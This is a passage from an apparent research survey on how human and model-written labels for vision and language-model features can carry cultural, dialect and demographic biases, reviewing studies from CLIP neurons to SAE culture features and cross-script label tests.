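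Berger and Ponti looked for such patterns in the Crossmodal-3600 captions, using 31 of the languages. For each kind of thing, they calculated the share of captions that mention it when it is in the picture. This share was high in every language for animals, food and people, at about two thirds. The share for the sky varied most between languages. In all 31 languages, photographs from Japanese-speaking areas drew more mentions of objects than photographs from English-speaking areas, which supports Miyamoto's point that some of the difference lies in the pictures.

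Only two people per language wrote these captions, so Berger and Ponti also compared English with Japanese in a larger collection of about 120,000 photographs, each with five English and five Japanese captions. The Japanese captions mentioned clothing about twice as often as the English ones and mountains 1.4 times as often. The English captions mentioned buildings and furniture 1.4 times as often, and water 1.3 times as often. These results only partly fit the older experiments, since a general Japanese preference for surroundings should also have led the Japanese captions to mention buildings and water more. The instructions may also have contributed, because only the English-speaking workers were told to leave out unimportant details.

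A labeler faces the same choice when a feature's top examples have several things in common. If every picture shows a man in a shirt in front of a building, a Japanese labeler might be more likely to mention the shirt and an English-speaking labeler more likely to mention the building, but nobody appears to have tested this on features.

Familiarity with an object also affects how people describe it. In the three-language comparison, every Dutch worker recognized the back of a street organ, as did two of the Germans. The Americans wrote phrases such as "an unusual looking vehicle". As a feature label, "unusual vehicles" would describe the labeler's experience more than the feature. A Dutch translation of that label would still lack the word for street organ that a Dutch reader expects. *Quantifying the Gaps Between Translation and Native Perception* (2024) likewise found that image search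 performs differently with captions written in a language than with captions translated into it from English.

### The same habits in machines

Captioning systems learn from such captions. In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022), Wang, Barocas and colleagues tested VinVL, a leading system of the time, on 17,360 photographs. They counted words for things no picture can show, words more specific than the picture allows, and visible things the captions left out. At least one of these occurred in 65 percent of the captions. Of these cases, 23 percent involved things no picture can show, 9 percent excessive detail and 68 percent omissions.

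Wang and colleagues call the 65 percent an upper bound. Their method counted "street" as more specific than "road", for example, and relied on incomplete lists of what each photograph contains. Most of the cases are plain errors, if they are errors at all. Many have nothing to do with stereotypes, but some seem to. The system added a beer to a picture of a man with a laptop, and wine to a picture of people in a kitchen, whom it described as a group of women. Stereotypes can therefore produce plain errors as well as unwarranted inferences. Checking the picture is enough to tell which of the two occurred, but finding the cause requires comparing many pictures.

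The researchers also found a pattern close to marking. VinVL was less likely to mention a tie when the main person in the picture was a woman, even after they accounted for the size and position of objects. Each caption that leaves out the tie is accurate, so readers can see the difference only by comparing captions for men and women.

Vision-language models, which take in both images and text, have replaced such systems and now write labels for visual features. *VisBias* (2025) lists words that several models used mainly for one group when compared with white men. For pictures of Asian people, "asian" appears in the lists for GPT-4V, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 Vision but not GPT-4o. The lists also include "laptop" and "desk", which may have been in the pictures. The difference between the models suggests that a labeler's tendency to mention race depends on which model a researcher chooses.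 All four models are old by the standards of late 2026.

Other recent work examines what models assume about people. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) found that vision-language models associate healthcare jobs with particular ages, genders and races. *StylisticBias* (2026) tested five openly available models, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, on generated faces. The researchers started with faces for 90 combinations of demographic traits, made variants of each face that differed in a single attribute, and had the models choose between fixed answers. They concluded that a few visual cues account for most of the models' social biases. None of these studies examined feature labels, but the *StylisticBias* method could be applied directly to features by recording a neuron's activation for each variant instead of a model's answer.

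### MILAN's face neurons

MILAN is a rare case in which the feature labels themselves contain demographic words. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues used it to test whether blurring the faces in a network's training images prevents the network from developing features for faces. MILAN labeled neurons in twelve networks trained on blurred images and in matching networks trained on ordinary ones, and the researchers inspected every neuron whose label contained "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth". They counted 213 neurons selective for human faces in the ordinary networks and 142 in those trained on blurred images, a third fewer.

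A few neurons in the blurred networks seemed to respond to particular groups, and the paper shows one for female faces and one for Asian faces. It adds that these neurons respond "preferentially (but not exclusively)" to the groups named. The label "female faces" leaves out that this is a difference of degree, so a reader who sees only the label will assume that the neuron ignores men.

Choosing a label also means choosing one of several possible explanations. Fifteen pictures of women may share long hair, makeup or a style of portrait, and any of these could activate the neuron. Pictures of men with long hair and women with short hair would separate the effect of sex from that of hair length. For the "Asian faces" neuron, a researcher could compare the average activation for each group using the portraits from Otterbacher's experiment, which all have the same clothing, background and pose.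 If the average were highest for Asian faces but well above zero for the others, "faces, especially Asian faces" would be accurate. If the averages were similar, the original pictures probably had something else in common, such as lighting or clothing.

Generated pictures could serve the same purpose, but the prompts would have to name the groups. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) found gender and skin tone biases in the people that two commercial image generators draw when the prompt mentions no demographic traits. A test that compared "Asian faces" with plain "faces" would therefore use the generator's default as its baseline.

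Marking can also hide a neuron's stronger response to the default group. Suppose 80 percent of the faces in a picture collection are white. A neuron that responds equally to everyone would have about 12 white faces among its 15 top examples. If a white face were four times as likely as any other to reach the top examples, about 14 of the 15 would be white. An annotator would probably write "faces" in both cases. A set of labels that includes "Asian faces" but never "white faces" is therefore weak evidence about the network, since annotators rarely write "white" whatever the neuron does.

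### The hand-named neurons in CLIP

People chose the names for the best-known features of this kind. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in the image-processing part of CLIP that respond to a subject in photographs, in drawings and as written words in a picture. They named each neuron after looking at hundreds of images and words that activated it.

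The neuron that Goh and colleagues named after Donald Trump is the best tested. They sorted about 650 images by hand and found that, at the highest activations, more than 90 percent related to Trump. They then searched for photographs of eleven public figures giving a speech at a microphone. Because the setting was the same for everyone, differences in activation had to come mainly from the person. The neuron responded far more to Trump than to anyone else, but also responded to associates such as Mike Pence. The name fairly describes the strongest responses but omits the association with people and symbols around him.

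The names of the region neurons leave out more, because these neurons respond to the faces of a region's most common ethnic group as well as to its place names, buildings and clothing. Goh and colleagues sorted over 400 images for one they call the East Africa neuron, without knowing how strongly each image activated it. Flags and country names produced the strongest responses. Medium responses, which are much more common, came mostly from pictures of people of African descent. A name that mentions only the region therefore omits ethnicity, which the neuron responds to most often. Testing the neuron on photographs of black people in Brazil or France, with nothing African in the background, would show how much the response depends on place.

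Even the region in the neuron's name is doubtful, because according to the chart of these results, the neuron responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", and Ghana is in West Africa. Either the name is an error or the text and the chart refer to different neurons. Testing the neuron on the names and outlines of all the African countries would settle the matter. Goh and colleagues write that they lacked the cultural knowledge to tell the model's three Africa neurons apart properly, and they had to look up "Imbewu", a South African television drama whose title appeared in an image generated from one of them.

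The order of the words in a name can also matter. Goh and colleagues mention a terrorism neuron that responds to the Middle East. OpenAI's summary, *Multimodal neurons*, describes what is apparently the same unit as a Middle East neuron associated with terrorism. The first description treats terrorism as the neuron's main subject and the Middle East as an association, while the second reverses them. Testing the neuron on images of terrorism elsewhere and on images of the Middle East unrelated to terrorism could show which description fits better.

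| Response to attacks elsewhere in the world | Response to everyday life in the Middle East | Name that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Weak | Terrorism |
| Weak | Strong | The Middle East |
| Strong | Strong | Terrorism or the Middle East |
| Weak | Weak | Terrorism in the Middle East |

The published evidence points to the third row. Goh and colleagues report a "terrorism/Islam" neuron, probably the same one, that responds to pictures of single words, including "Attack" and "Muslim" each on its own. The association also appears in the model as a whole. When they compared the model's responses to pictures of different words, "Muslims" was closer to "Terrorist" than any other word that did not contain "terror". Here the stereotype is in the network, so a label that includes it is accurate.

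The labelers may have read their own assumptions into another neuron, which responds to Latin America. The paper calls it an "immigration" neuron in one place and, apparently, an "illegal immigration" neuron in another. Comparing its responses to pictures of citizenship ceremonies and visa offices with its responses to pictures of border fences would show whether the word "illegal" is justified.

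### Why a label may need to name the trait

Banning all words for ethnicity, sex and religion to keep stereotypes out of labels would also exclude words that are sometimes accurate and that auditors need. OpenAI reports a CLIP neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. A labeler avoiding any mention of skin color might call it "faces and apes", and a search for racial bias would miss it. Similarly, MILAN's ability to write "Asian" helped Hernandez and colleagues learn that features for particular groups remained after blurring.

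Fixed lists need demographic words too. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) describes tools that match parts of CLIP, called attention heads, with phrases from a large dictionary. Researchers had used these tools to find heads for color, texture and object structure, but never for demographic bias. The new study added demographic and occupational phrases to the dictionary, so they could compete with thousands of general descriptions, and ranked the heads by how much they contributed to the bias.

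The same need arises with training data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) added labels for gender and ethnicity to a collection of some 400 million images with text, which made it possible to measure two patterns. Crime-related content was disproportionately linked to men and to people who appeared Black or Middle Eastern. How often words and genders occurred together in the data predicted 60 to 70 percent of the gender bias in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion.

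Automatic classifiers assigned these labels based on appearance, and Girrbach and colleagues describe them as perceived gender and perceived ethnicity. A feature tested against such data may respond to faces that a classifier categorizes as Asian, which is a narrower finding than the label "Asian people" suggests.

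## Slang, dialect and cultural defaults in labels of text features

Language models learn from text by many kinds of speakers, so some of their features respond to slang or dialects that the labeler does not use. The labeler may misread this text, or understand it but describe it by how it differs from the labeler's own English. No published study appears to have tested whether this happens in feature labels. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people or models rated how offensive texts were, and from recent work on features that respond to particular countries.

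### Four labels for the same texts

A dialect is a variety of a language with its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation, shared by the people of a region or social group. Slang is informal words and phrases that a group uses in place of standard ones, often for only a few years. A reclaimed slur, such as "queer", is a word that outsiders used to insult a group and that its members now use among themselves without insult. It can still offend when an outsider uses it.

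Most of the rating studies concern African American English (AAE). *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a set of varieties of U.S. English common among Black speakers but not limited to them. Many African Americans use it only in some settings, or never.

Suppose a feature's top-activating examples are posts like "ain't no problem in cutting ppl off", from the same study. The double negative "ain't no" is grammatical in AAE and several other dialects. "Ppl" is a shortened spelling found in many dialects, and "cutting off" is an everyday idiom. A labeler might call the feature "slang", "informal text", "ungrammatical text" or "African American English". All four labels could fit the top examples, but they would predict different activity on other sentences.

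| Test sentence | "Slang" | "Informal" | "Ungrammatical" | "African American English" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He be working Tuesdays. | Silent | Unclear | Depends on whose grammar | Active |
| We were gutted about the result. | Active | Active | Silent | Silent |
| Can't make it tonight, sorry! | Silent | Active | Silent | Silent |
| Shop the to went she. | Silent | Silent | Active | Silent |

In AAE, "be" before a verb marks a habit, so the first sentence means that he usually works on Tuesdays. It is grammatical in AAE but not in standard English. A labeler who writes "ungrammatical" is treating standard English as the only grammar. A scorer that applies the same standard may still predict the feature's activity well from that label.

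The feature could also respond to something narrower than any of the four labels. If it responded to a missing "is", as in "she home", it would also be active on newspaper headlines such as "President in Paris", which no labeler would call slang or AAE. The label "Black speakers" would require more assumptions than any of the four, because it describes the writers, whom the excerpts do not show.

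### How raters judge dialect

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of tweets that online workers had rated for toxic language. They used a program to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English (AAE), based on its words. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the rating "offensive" in a collection of about 25,000 tweets, and 0.35 with the rating "abusive" in another of about 100,000. These correlations do not prove that the workers misread AAE, because the tweets were not a random sample. The makers of the smaller collection had gathered it by searching for terms from a hate speech database.

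An experiment in the same paper gives better evidence. Sap and colleagues had workers rate 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five ratings per tweet in each. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw the dialect a program had detected, and a third saw the tweet with the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. The table gives the ratings of the AAE tweets as percentages.

| Question | What workers saw | Yes | Maybe | No |
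|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could it offend anyone? | Tweet only | 42.5 | 25.1 | 32.3 |
| | Tweet and dialect | 33.1 | 22.7 | 44.1 |
| | Tweet and likely race | 30.1 | 28.4 | 41.4 |
| Does it offend you? | Tweet only | 26.9 | 12.5 | 60.6 |
| | Tweet and dialect | 23.2 | 12.8 | 64.0 |
| | Tweet and likely race | 18.0 | 15.0 | 67.0 |

Both kinds of information lowered the ratings for the first question. For the second, only the drop in the race condition was statistically significant. But the instructions in both conditions also told the workers that certain words are harmless in AAE or when Black people use them, and gave examples. Some workers may have learned something about the language, while others may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that a wish not to seem prejudiced could have influenced the answers, and that about 75 percent of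 the workers were white.

Like the workers who saw only the tweet, a feature labeler usually doesn't know who wrote a text or in what dialect, because most pipelines supply excerpts without that information. If a feature responded to AAE, a labeler who judged the posts as those workers did might well call it "offensive language". Disclosing the dialect is harder to do for labels than for ratings, because it tells the labeler what the label should be, while a rater still has to decide whether the tweet is offensive.

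Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues later asked whether raters' identities and beliefs affect their judgments. In one study, 641 people in the United States rated the same 15 posts, five of them in AAE. White and Black raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these posts as slightly more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, or less than 1 percent of the variation. Beliefs mattered far more for five posts with anti-Black content, which higher-scoring raters judged less racist, with a correlation of −0.57, or about a third of the variation.

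Their other study had fewer raters (173) and more posts (571), with six ratings per post. Conservative raters and those with more traditional values found the AAE posts somewhat more offensive, though these posts could also contain swearing and slurs. The clearest difference was that conservative raters judged posts containing a reclaimed slur considerably more racist. Labelers may therefore disagree more about a single word whose meaning depends on the speaker than about dialect itself.

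Raters can also fail to understand a text. *D3CODE* (2024) collected ratings of English comments from several regions. Raters from North America, Western Europe and Oceania were more likely to report that they had not understood a comment than raters from regions such as Latin America, the Arab world and sub-Saharan Africa. It seems unlikely that the first group understood English less well, so they may have been more willing to admit confusion. An explainer that must always return a label cannot report confusion, so if it does not recognize a slang term, it will have to guess, and the guess will look like any other label.

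### How much demographics explain

Several recent studies suggest that a rater's background only weakly predicts how that person will rate a text. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people from five tasks, including judgments of offensiveness, politeness and sentiment. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict each rating from the text and different facts about the rater. Adding age, gender, race and education improved the predictions slightly. Adding an identification number, which let the model learn each person's habits, improved them much more. Demographic details gave almost no benefit for raters the model had not seen in training. Most of the slight improvement from these details came from raters with a unique combination of traits, which identified them much as an identification number would.

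*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much raters' demographic traits explain differences in their offensiveness ratings across three collections. For a given text, no single trait explained more than 6.2 percent of the variation between raters. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63 and 71 percent.

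These percentages are easy to misread, because a trait can explain little of the variation even when groups differ noticeably. Suppose that two groups of equal size rate a phrase, and that 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other call it offensive. Each group is 10 points from the overall average of 50 percent, so group membership explains

0.10² / (0.50 × 0.50) = 0.04

or 4 percent of the variation. Two raters from the same group agree 52 percent of the time, and two from different groups 48 percent. A gap of 20 points therefore produces figures of about the size that Wang and colleagues found. It would be nearly invisible in a comparison of two individuals, but clear in the averages of two large groups.

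Wang and colleagues make the same point about averages. If individual differences have a variance of σ², they add σ²/n to the variance of the average of n independent raters. This shrinks as n grows, while a systematic difference between groups remains. They also tested nine language models without further training. When the models were given a rater's demographic details and asked to reason about their effect, the F1 score for individual ratings, a measure of accuracy, rose only from 0.41 to 0.43, but the squared error for the average rating of each text fell by a third. Part of this improvement may be mechanical, because a model that knows nothing about the raters has little reason to vary its yes-or-no answers, so its averages tend toward 0 or 1.

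A rater's trait may also matter only for certain texts. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analyzed four collections of ratings of harmful language. In two of them, they found no reliable effect of any rater trait by itself, but did find effects of traits combined with each other or with the wording. For example, hateful words raised older raters' ratings more than younger raters' ratings. In another collection, women seemed to give higher ratings to texts with slurs about prostitution. These patterns varied a good deal between collections. When Maurer and colleagues split the raters of one collection into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

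A result from Maurer and colleagues shows how slang can create a false cultural difference. Hindu raters seemed to judge texts with many nonstandard words as less hateful. The researchers found that texts with many slang words, misspellings and non-Latin characters had by chance gone to more Hindu raters, who tended to rate those particular texts as not hateful. A study that gave different features to different labelers could make the same mistake.

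Some evidence points to larger effects of background. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that ethnicity had a significant effect on sexism ratings. The odds that raters from Africa would call a tweet sexist were 0.06 times those of the comparison group. Still, differences between tweets accounted for 92 percent of the variance in ratings, which leaves 8 percent for demographics and everything else.

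Based on these studies, knowing a labeler's age, race or gender is unlikely to help much in predicting a particular label. Labelers may still misdescribe dialect, however. Orlikowski and colleagues' four traits do not include whether a rater speaks the dialect in question, and comparing raters cannot reveal an error they all share, because it produces no disagreement. In the 2019 experiment, the same kind of workers gave different answers when the instructions changed.

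When thousands of people rate something, one person's habits hardly affect the average. But a single explainer may label every feature in a directory, and its habits will then appear throughout, whether or not they resemble those of any human group.

### Language models as labelers

A model can learn a prejudice against dialect from ratings. Sap, Card and colleagues trained a classifier on the smaller collection of tweets and tested it on tweets that workers had not found offensive. It flagged 46 percent of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9 percent of those in English associated with white speakers. The classifier probably made these errors by treating common AAE words as signs of offense.

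Language processing tools may also fail to recognize dialect text as English. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) cites evidence that widely used language classifiers make this mistake more often with African American English (AAE). If researchers used such a tool to select English text for a labeling pipeline, they would remove some of the excerpts that could show how a feature responds to AAE.

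Larger language models can judge dialect speakers harshly without mentioning race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues asked models about the writers of texts in African American English (AAE) and standard American English. The models associated AAE with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs, but described African Americans more positively when asked about them directly. An explainer with the same tendency might avoid the word "Black" and still write "uneducated speech". The newest model tested was GPT-4, so the findings do not show how current explainers behave, but they are a reason to test them.

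*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) cites a study in which most models' subjective judgments were closer to those of white participants than to those of Asian or Black participants. It also describes a control from other research, in which the prompt contains irrelevant details such as a favorite planet. If these details change a model's answers as much as demographic details do, the effect of the demographic details is weak evidence about demographics.

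In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested which culture a model defaults to when the prompt names none. They gave Gemma 2 9B, an openly available model from Google, creative tasks such as writing a story about a boy and his kite. They then compared the SAE features active in each answer with the typical pattern for each of 22 countries. The closest match was the United States for 33.1 percent of the answers and the United Kingdom for 26.9 percent. When the prompt included a sentence such as "I am from Egypt", these two countries together were still the closest match for about 35 percent of answers across all the countries named.

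The method has to match every answer to some country, even an explanation of photosynthesis, so the 60 percent is not the share of answers with recognizably American or British content. In one story whose prompt named no country, a boy called Leo flies a kite he built with his grandfather, and little in the published excerpt is specific to any country. When the prompt names Egypt, the boy is called Youssef and the kite has an Arabic name.

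If explainers share this default, they might mark nationality as caption writers mark ethnicity. A feature that responds to Diwali might be labeled "Indian festivals" and one that responds to Thanksgiving just "holidays". Khanuja and colleagues' tables include labels such as "American identity and culture", so explainers do sometimes name America. But those features seem to respond to words such as "American", so the labeler could hardly avoid naming it. Features for customs that Americans rarely think of as American would be a better test.

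### Country tags as labels for culture

Researchers who look for "culture" features usually begin with a list of countries, which limits the possible answers in the same way as a fixed list of image concepts. Khanuja and colleagues used 4,334 statements about customs, food and social rules, each tagged with one of the 22 countries. About half came from an existing collection, and GPT-4.1 wrote the rest. The researchers ranked features by mutual information, which measures how much a feature's activity reveals about the tag:

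I(A; C) = Σ P(a, c) · log [P(a, c) / (P(a) · P(c))]

Here a is the feature's activity, c is the country tag, and the sum runs over all combinations of the two. A feature that is equally active for every country scores zero.

A high score does not show which country a feature represents. Suppose the tags Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom are equally common. A feature active on every Japanese statement and no others provides 0.92 bits of information about the tag. So does a feature active on every American and British statement but no Japanese ones. Khanuja and colleagues therefore compare each feature's average activity across countries to decide which country it represents.

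The score also does not show what in the statements activated the feature. Every statement in the original collection contains its country's name or a variant of it. When the researchers used only these statements with a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, 14.1 percent of the selected features came from the model's first layer, where features often respond to single words. After they added the GPT-4.1 statements, which had to avoid such names, the share fell to 0.2 percent. Only 888 of the 4,473 features selected from the original statements were also selected from the full set. The highest-ranked features were largely the same, but most of the others depended on which statements the researchers used.

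Khanuja and colleagues interpreted the larger model's features by looking up their Neuronpedia labels. Some of these labels do not fit the country tags.

| Country tag | Published label of a feature listed for that country |
|---|---|
| South Korea | Chinese people and culture |
| Thailand | African countries and geography |
| Australia | India and its aspects or connections |
| Turkey | Arabic and Islamic culture |
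| Russia | Sanctions and international relations |

The feature in the first row is also among the most active for China, Japan and Thailand. It may respond to East Asia in general. If so, "Chinese" is too narrow and probably reflects the country that appeared most often in the labeler's examples. Or the label may be right, with the feature responding to Chinese elements that Korean and Thai customs share. Testing the feature on Korean and Thai statements with no connection to China would help distinguish these explanations. The label in the second row is harder to explain. If the feature responds to the names of many less frequently mentioned countries, both the label and the tag are too narrow.

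The Russian example is different because the label and the tag could both be accurate. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that Russia appears in the model's training data mainly in connection with geopolitics. Calling the feature "Russian culture" because of its tag would hide this association, which the label preserves.

Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026), in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, covered 14 countries and regions, including Assam and Northern Nigeria. They gave each feature two scores for each culture. The first is the feature's average activity on prompts about that culture minus its average on prompts about the others. The second starts from the same average but subtracts the feature's average on the same questions without the cultural information. A typical prompt asks for the most famous traditional sport in a named country, so a feature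 that responded only to the country's name would score high on both.

Zou and colleagues argue that their features represent something more abstract than names. The same features tended to rank highest when the questions were reworded. Removing the top ten features in one layer of Gemma 2 9B reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions from about 0.57 to 0.31, while removing ten random features had little effect. This is good evidence that the model uses these features to answer the questions. However, the example rewordings they publish keep the name of the country, and a model that could no longer identify the country would also choose the wrong sport. Repeating the test with questions that describe a place without naming it would separate knowledge of a culture from recognition of its name.

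Khanuja and colleagues concede that tagging by country hides differences within each country, and Zou and colleagues note that their mostly English material may reflect Western interpretations. The tags are too coarse to be useful for dialect. The tag "United States" covers AAE and every other American dialect, so no tag on the list would fit a feature that distinguishes between them.

### An experiment on dialect features

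*Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is the closest study of features for ways of speaking, but it uses audio. It trains SAEs on speech representations and uses the resulting features to classify accents. This can show that features carry information about accent, but not how a labeler would describe those features.

An experiment on labels could begin with pairs of sentences that have the same meaning in AAE and in standard American English, written or checked by people who speak both. Researchers would run the pairs through a language model and select sparse autoencoder features that are consistently more active on the AAE versions. They would then test what each feature responds to, using sentences like those in the first table in the discussion of "slang" and "ungrammatical" labels. They would have to do this before labeling the features,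 because otherwise they couldn't tell whether "informal text" was a mistake or an accurate description of a feature for informality.

People who speak AAE, people who do not, and several explainers would all label every feature from the same excerpts. Because every labeler would label every feature, the design would avoid the accidental pattern that Maurer and colleagues found. Without naming the dialect, the instructions in one condition would add that the excerpts may come from any variety of English and that unfamiliar grammar is not necessarily an error. As a placebo, another condition would add an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

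Readers who did not know who wrote each label would then sort the labels by whether they named a dialect, described a level of formality, reported an error or expressed disapproval. Some readers should speak AAE, since others may not notice a disparaging word. If 60 percent of labels in one condition and 40 percent in another described the text as incorrect, about 100 labels per condition would usually be enough to detect the difference.

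Repeating the procedure with Scottish or Appalachian English would show whether labelers treat all unfamiliar dialects alike. If they labeled one feature "Scottish English" and a comparable AAE feature "broken English", unfamiliarity alone could not explain the difference.

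## The examples and languages the labeler is shown

If several labelers describe the same excerpts differently, the difference must come from the labelers, but a mistake they all make may come from the excerpts. Even a labeler with no prejudices will write "church weddings" if every excerpt mentions a church. Researchers can separate the two influences by changing one and keeping the other fixed. They have done this with feature labels in several studies, whose findings apply more directly here than those about captions and ratings, although none of the studies was designed to look for stereotypes.

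### The corpus

Before labeling, researchers choose a corpus, the texts they run through the network. A feature that none of these texts activates has no top examples and gets no label. Paulo and colleagues measured how often this happens for an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on Gemma 2 9B. When they used 10 million tokens from a public collection of web text, cut into passages of 256 tokens, an average of 15 percent of the features in a layer were never active. The share fell to 5 percent with passages of 1,024 tokens, and to 1 percent with short passages from a corpus closer to the SAE's training data. Features for rare languages or local customs could easily be among the features that get no label.

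The corpus also affects which meaning a labeler sees in a feature. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed this with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. People interpreted the same direction in BERT differently depending on which corpus its top examples came from. A neuron could appear to encode a single, simple concept when it encoded something far more complex.

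The explanation is partly geometric. BERT turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, so each sentence is a point in a space with many dimensions. The sentences that activate a neuron most are the points furthest in one direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that common corpora contain only narrow slices of the possible English sentences, so each corpus fills its own region of the space. Sentences with similar meanings also lie close together, so the few points at the far edge of a region will tend to resemble each other even if the direction has no single meaning. Combinations of neurons produced the same illusion.

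The same mechanism could produce what looks like a cultural bias. Suppose a feature responds to bat-and-ball games of all kinds. Its top examples would mostly be about cricket in a collection of Indian newspapers and about baseball in a collection of American ones. A labeler could therefore name the feature "cricket" or "baseball" without favoring either country.

BERT is an old model, and its neurons probably mix meanings more often than SAE features do. More recent evidence on SAE features is harder to interpret. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared labels across four corpora, including Wikipedia and computer code. Automatic measures of text similarity rated the labels as very similar, although the labels' scores varied considerably between corpora. The corpus may therefore affect the wording of SAE labels less than it affected the descriptions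 of BERT's neurons. But such measures could also rate "cricket" and "baseball" as similar, because the two words appear in similar sentences.

### The cut-off and features with several meanings

Researchers also decide how strongly a feature must respond to an excerpt before a labeler sees that excerpt. If a feature is active on one token in a thousand, it is active 10,000 times in 10 million tokens, and a labeler who receives the 20 strongest examples sees 0.2 percent of them. If the feature responds most strongly to church weddings and a little less to temple weddings, all 20 examples may come from churches. The label "church weddings" would then fit every example the labeler saw but leave out the temple weddings that also activate the feature.

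A wider sample would include the temples, just as it added "Buffy" to the examples for the feature whose top examples had suggested buffers. But Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from random samples sometimes fit the strongest examples less well. Taking examples from every tenth of the activation range can also produce labels too broad to be informative.

Excerpts of 32 tokens are too short to reveal a feature that depends on a whole paragraph, and Paulo and colleagues expect their method to describe such features poorly. They also found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple pattern in common, so a labeler who sees only those texts is unlikely to write "reputation".

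Some newer methods give a feature more than one label. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues collect 1,000 excerpts from the top 1 percent of a feature's activation range. A program sorts them into five groups by meaning, and a language model labels each group from the 20 excerpts that activate the feature most strongly. The researchers tried this on a GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning. The new labels included "Personal experiences or opinions" and "Indefinite articles before contextual nouns", which have little in common.

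The program always makes five groups, so the number of labels is not evidence about the feature. To test the labels, Kopf and colleagues generated texts that fit each one and measured how well the neuron's activity separated them from other texts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For GPT-2 XL, the best of the five labels averaged 0.85, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's single labels. But choosing the best of five labels raises the score by itself. When the researchers labeled groups of random sentences, the best of five still averaged 0.68. The improvement from 0.68 to 0.85 is therefore the fairer measure of what the method adds.

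For SAE features the method added little. The best of its five labels matched a competing method's labels on one model (0.57 for both) and scored slightly lower on another (0.54 against 0.58). Giving a feature several labels also cannot make up for a narrow corpus. All the excerpts came from the English part of a large web collection, and *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* acknowledges that this ties the labels to that corpus and may hide rare patterns. In *SAGE* (2025), an agent instead proposes several explanations of an SAE feature, then tests and refines them.

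Kopf and colleagues also had one of their team label the excerpts for six features without seeing the language model's labels. For one neuron, both labels mentioned US presidents and special occasions, but the researcher also wrote "separation" and "encryption", while the model wrote "recollection" and "personal experiences". Both had the same excerpts, so these differences came from the labelers.

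### One language in two alphabets

Most of the excerpts in these studies are in English, but the labels seldom mention it. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether labels still hold when the same content appears in another language or script. Serbian suits this test because its speakers use both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a program can convert text from one to the other without loss, keeping the words, grammar and meaning the same.

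Karne took 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations, about 100 each from news, children's books and travel guides. Each sentence appeared in English, Russian, Serbian in Latin script and Serbian in Cyrillic. Every version had a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length for comparison, which made 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases, and two native speakers of each language checked them. The speakers accepted 96 percent of the English paraphrases and 71 percent of the Serbian ones without changes, and corrected the rest.

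Karne studied Gemma 3 27B, using an SAE with 16,384 features at each layer, and first checked whether any features respond to the same meaning in different languages. For each pair of texts, Karne divided the number of features active on both by the number active on either. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase scored 0.39 on average, compared with 0.13 for an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one. The same Serbian sentence in two alphabets scored 0.73. Some features therefore seem to respond to content in more than one language.

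To test the labels, Karne selected features that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. These two versions served as anchors, which means that a feature had to respond to both before it could enter the test. Karne then looked up each feature's label on Neuronpedia and used a language model to discard labels about spelling, formatting or a particular language. What remained were pairs, each consisting of one feature with a label about content and one sentence that had activated it in English and Russian. If the label is right about the feature, and the sentence contains what the label names, the feature should also be active on the other versions. The miss rate is the share of pairs for which it is not:

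miss rate = pairs in which the feature is silent on the new version / all pairs

One pair consists of a feature labeled "political leaders" and a sentence in which a man named Hu encourages developing countries to avoid an old path. The feature was active on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions but not on the Cyrillic-script Serbian version, so the pair adds one miss to the Serbian Cyrillic count and none to the Latin count.

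At layer 53, the deepest of the four layers with labels, there were 1,392 pairs. Karne's percentages correspond to about 482 misses in Cyrillic and 357 in Latin script:

482 / 1,392 = 0.346, or 34.6 percent

357 / 1,392 = 0.256, or 25.6 percent

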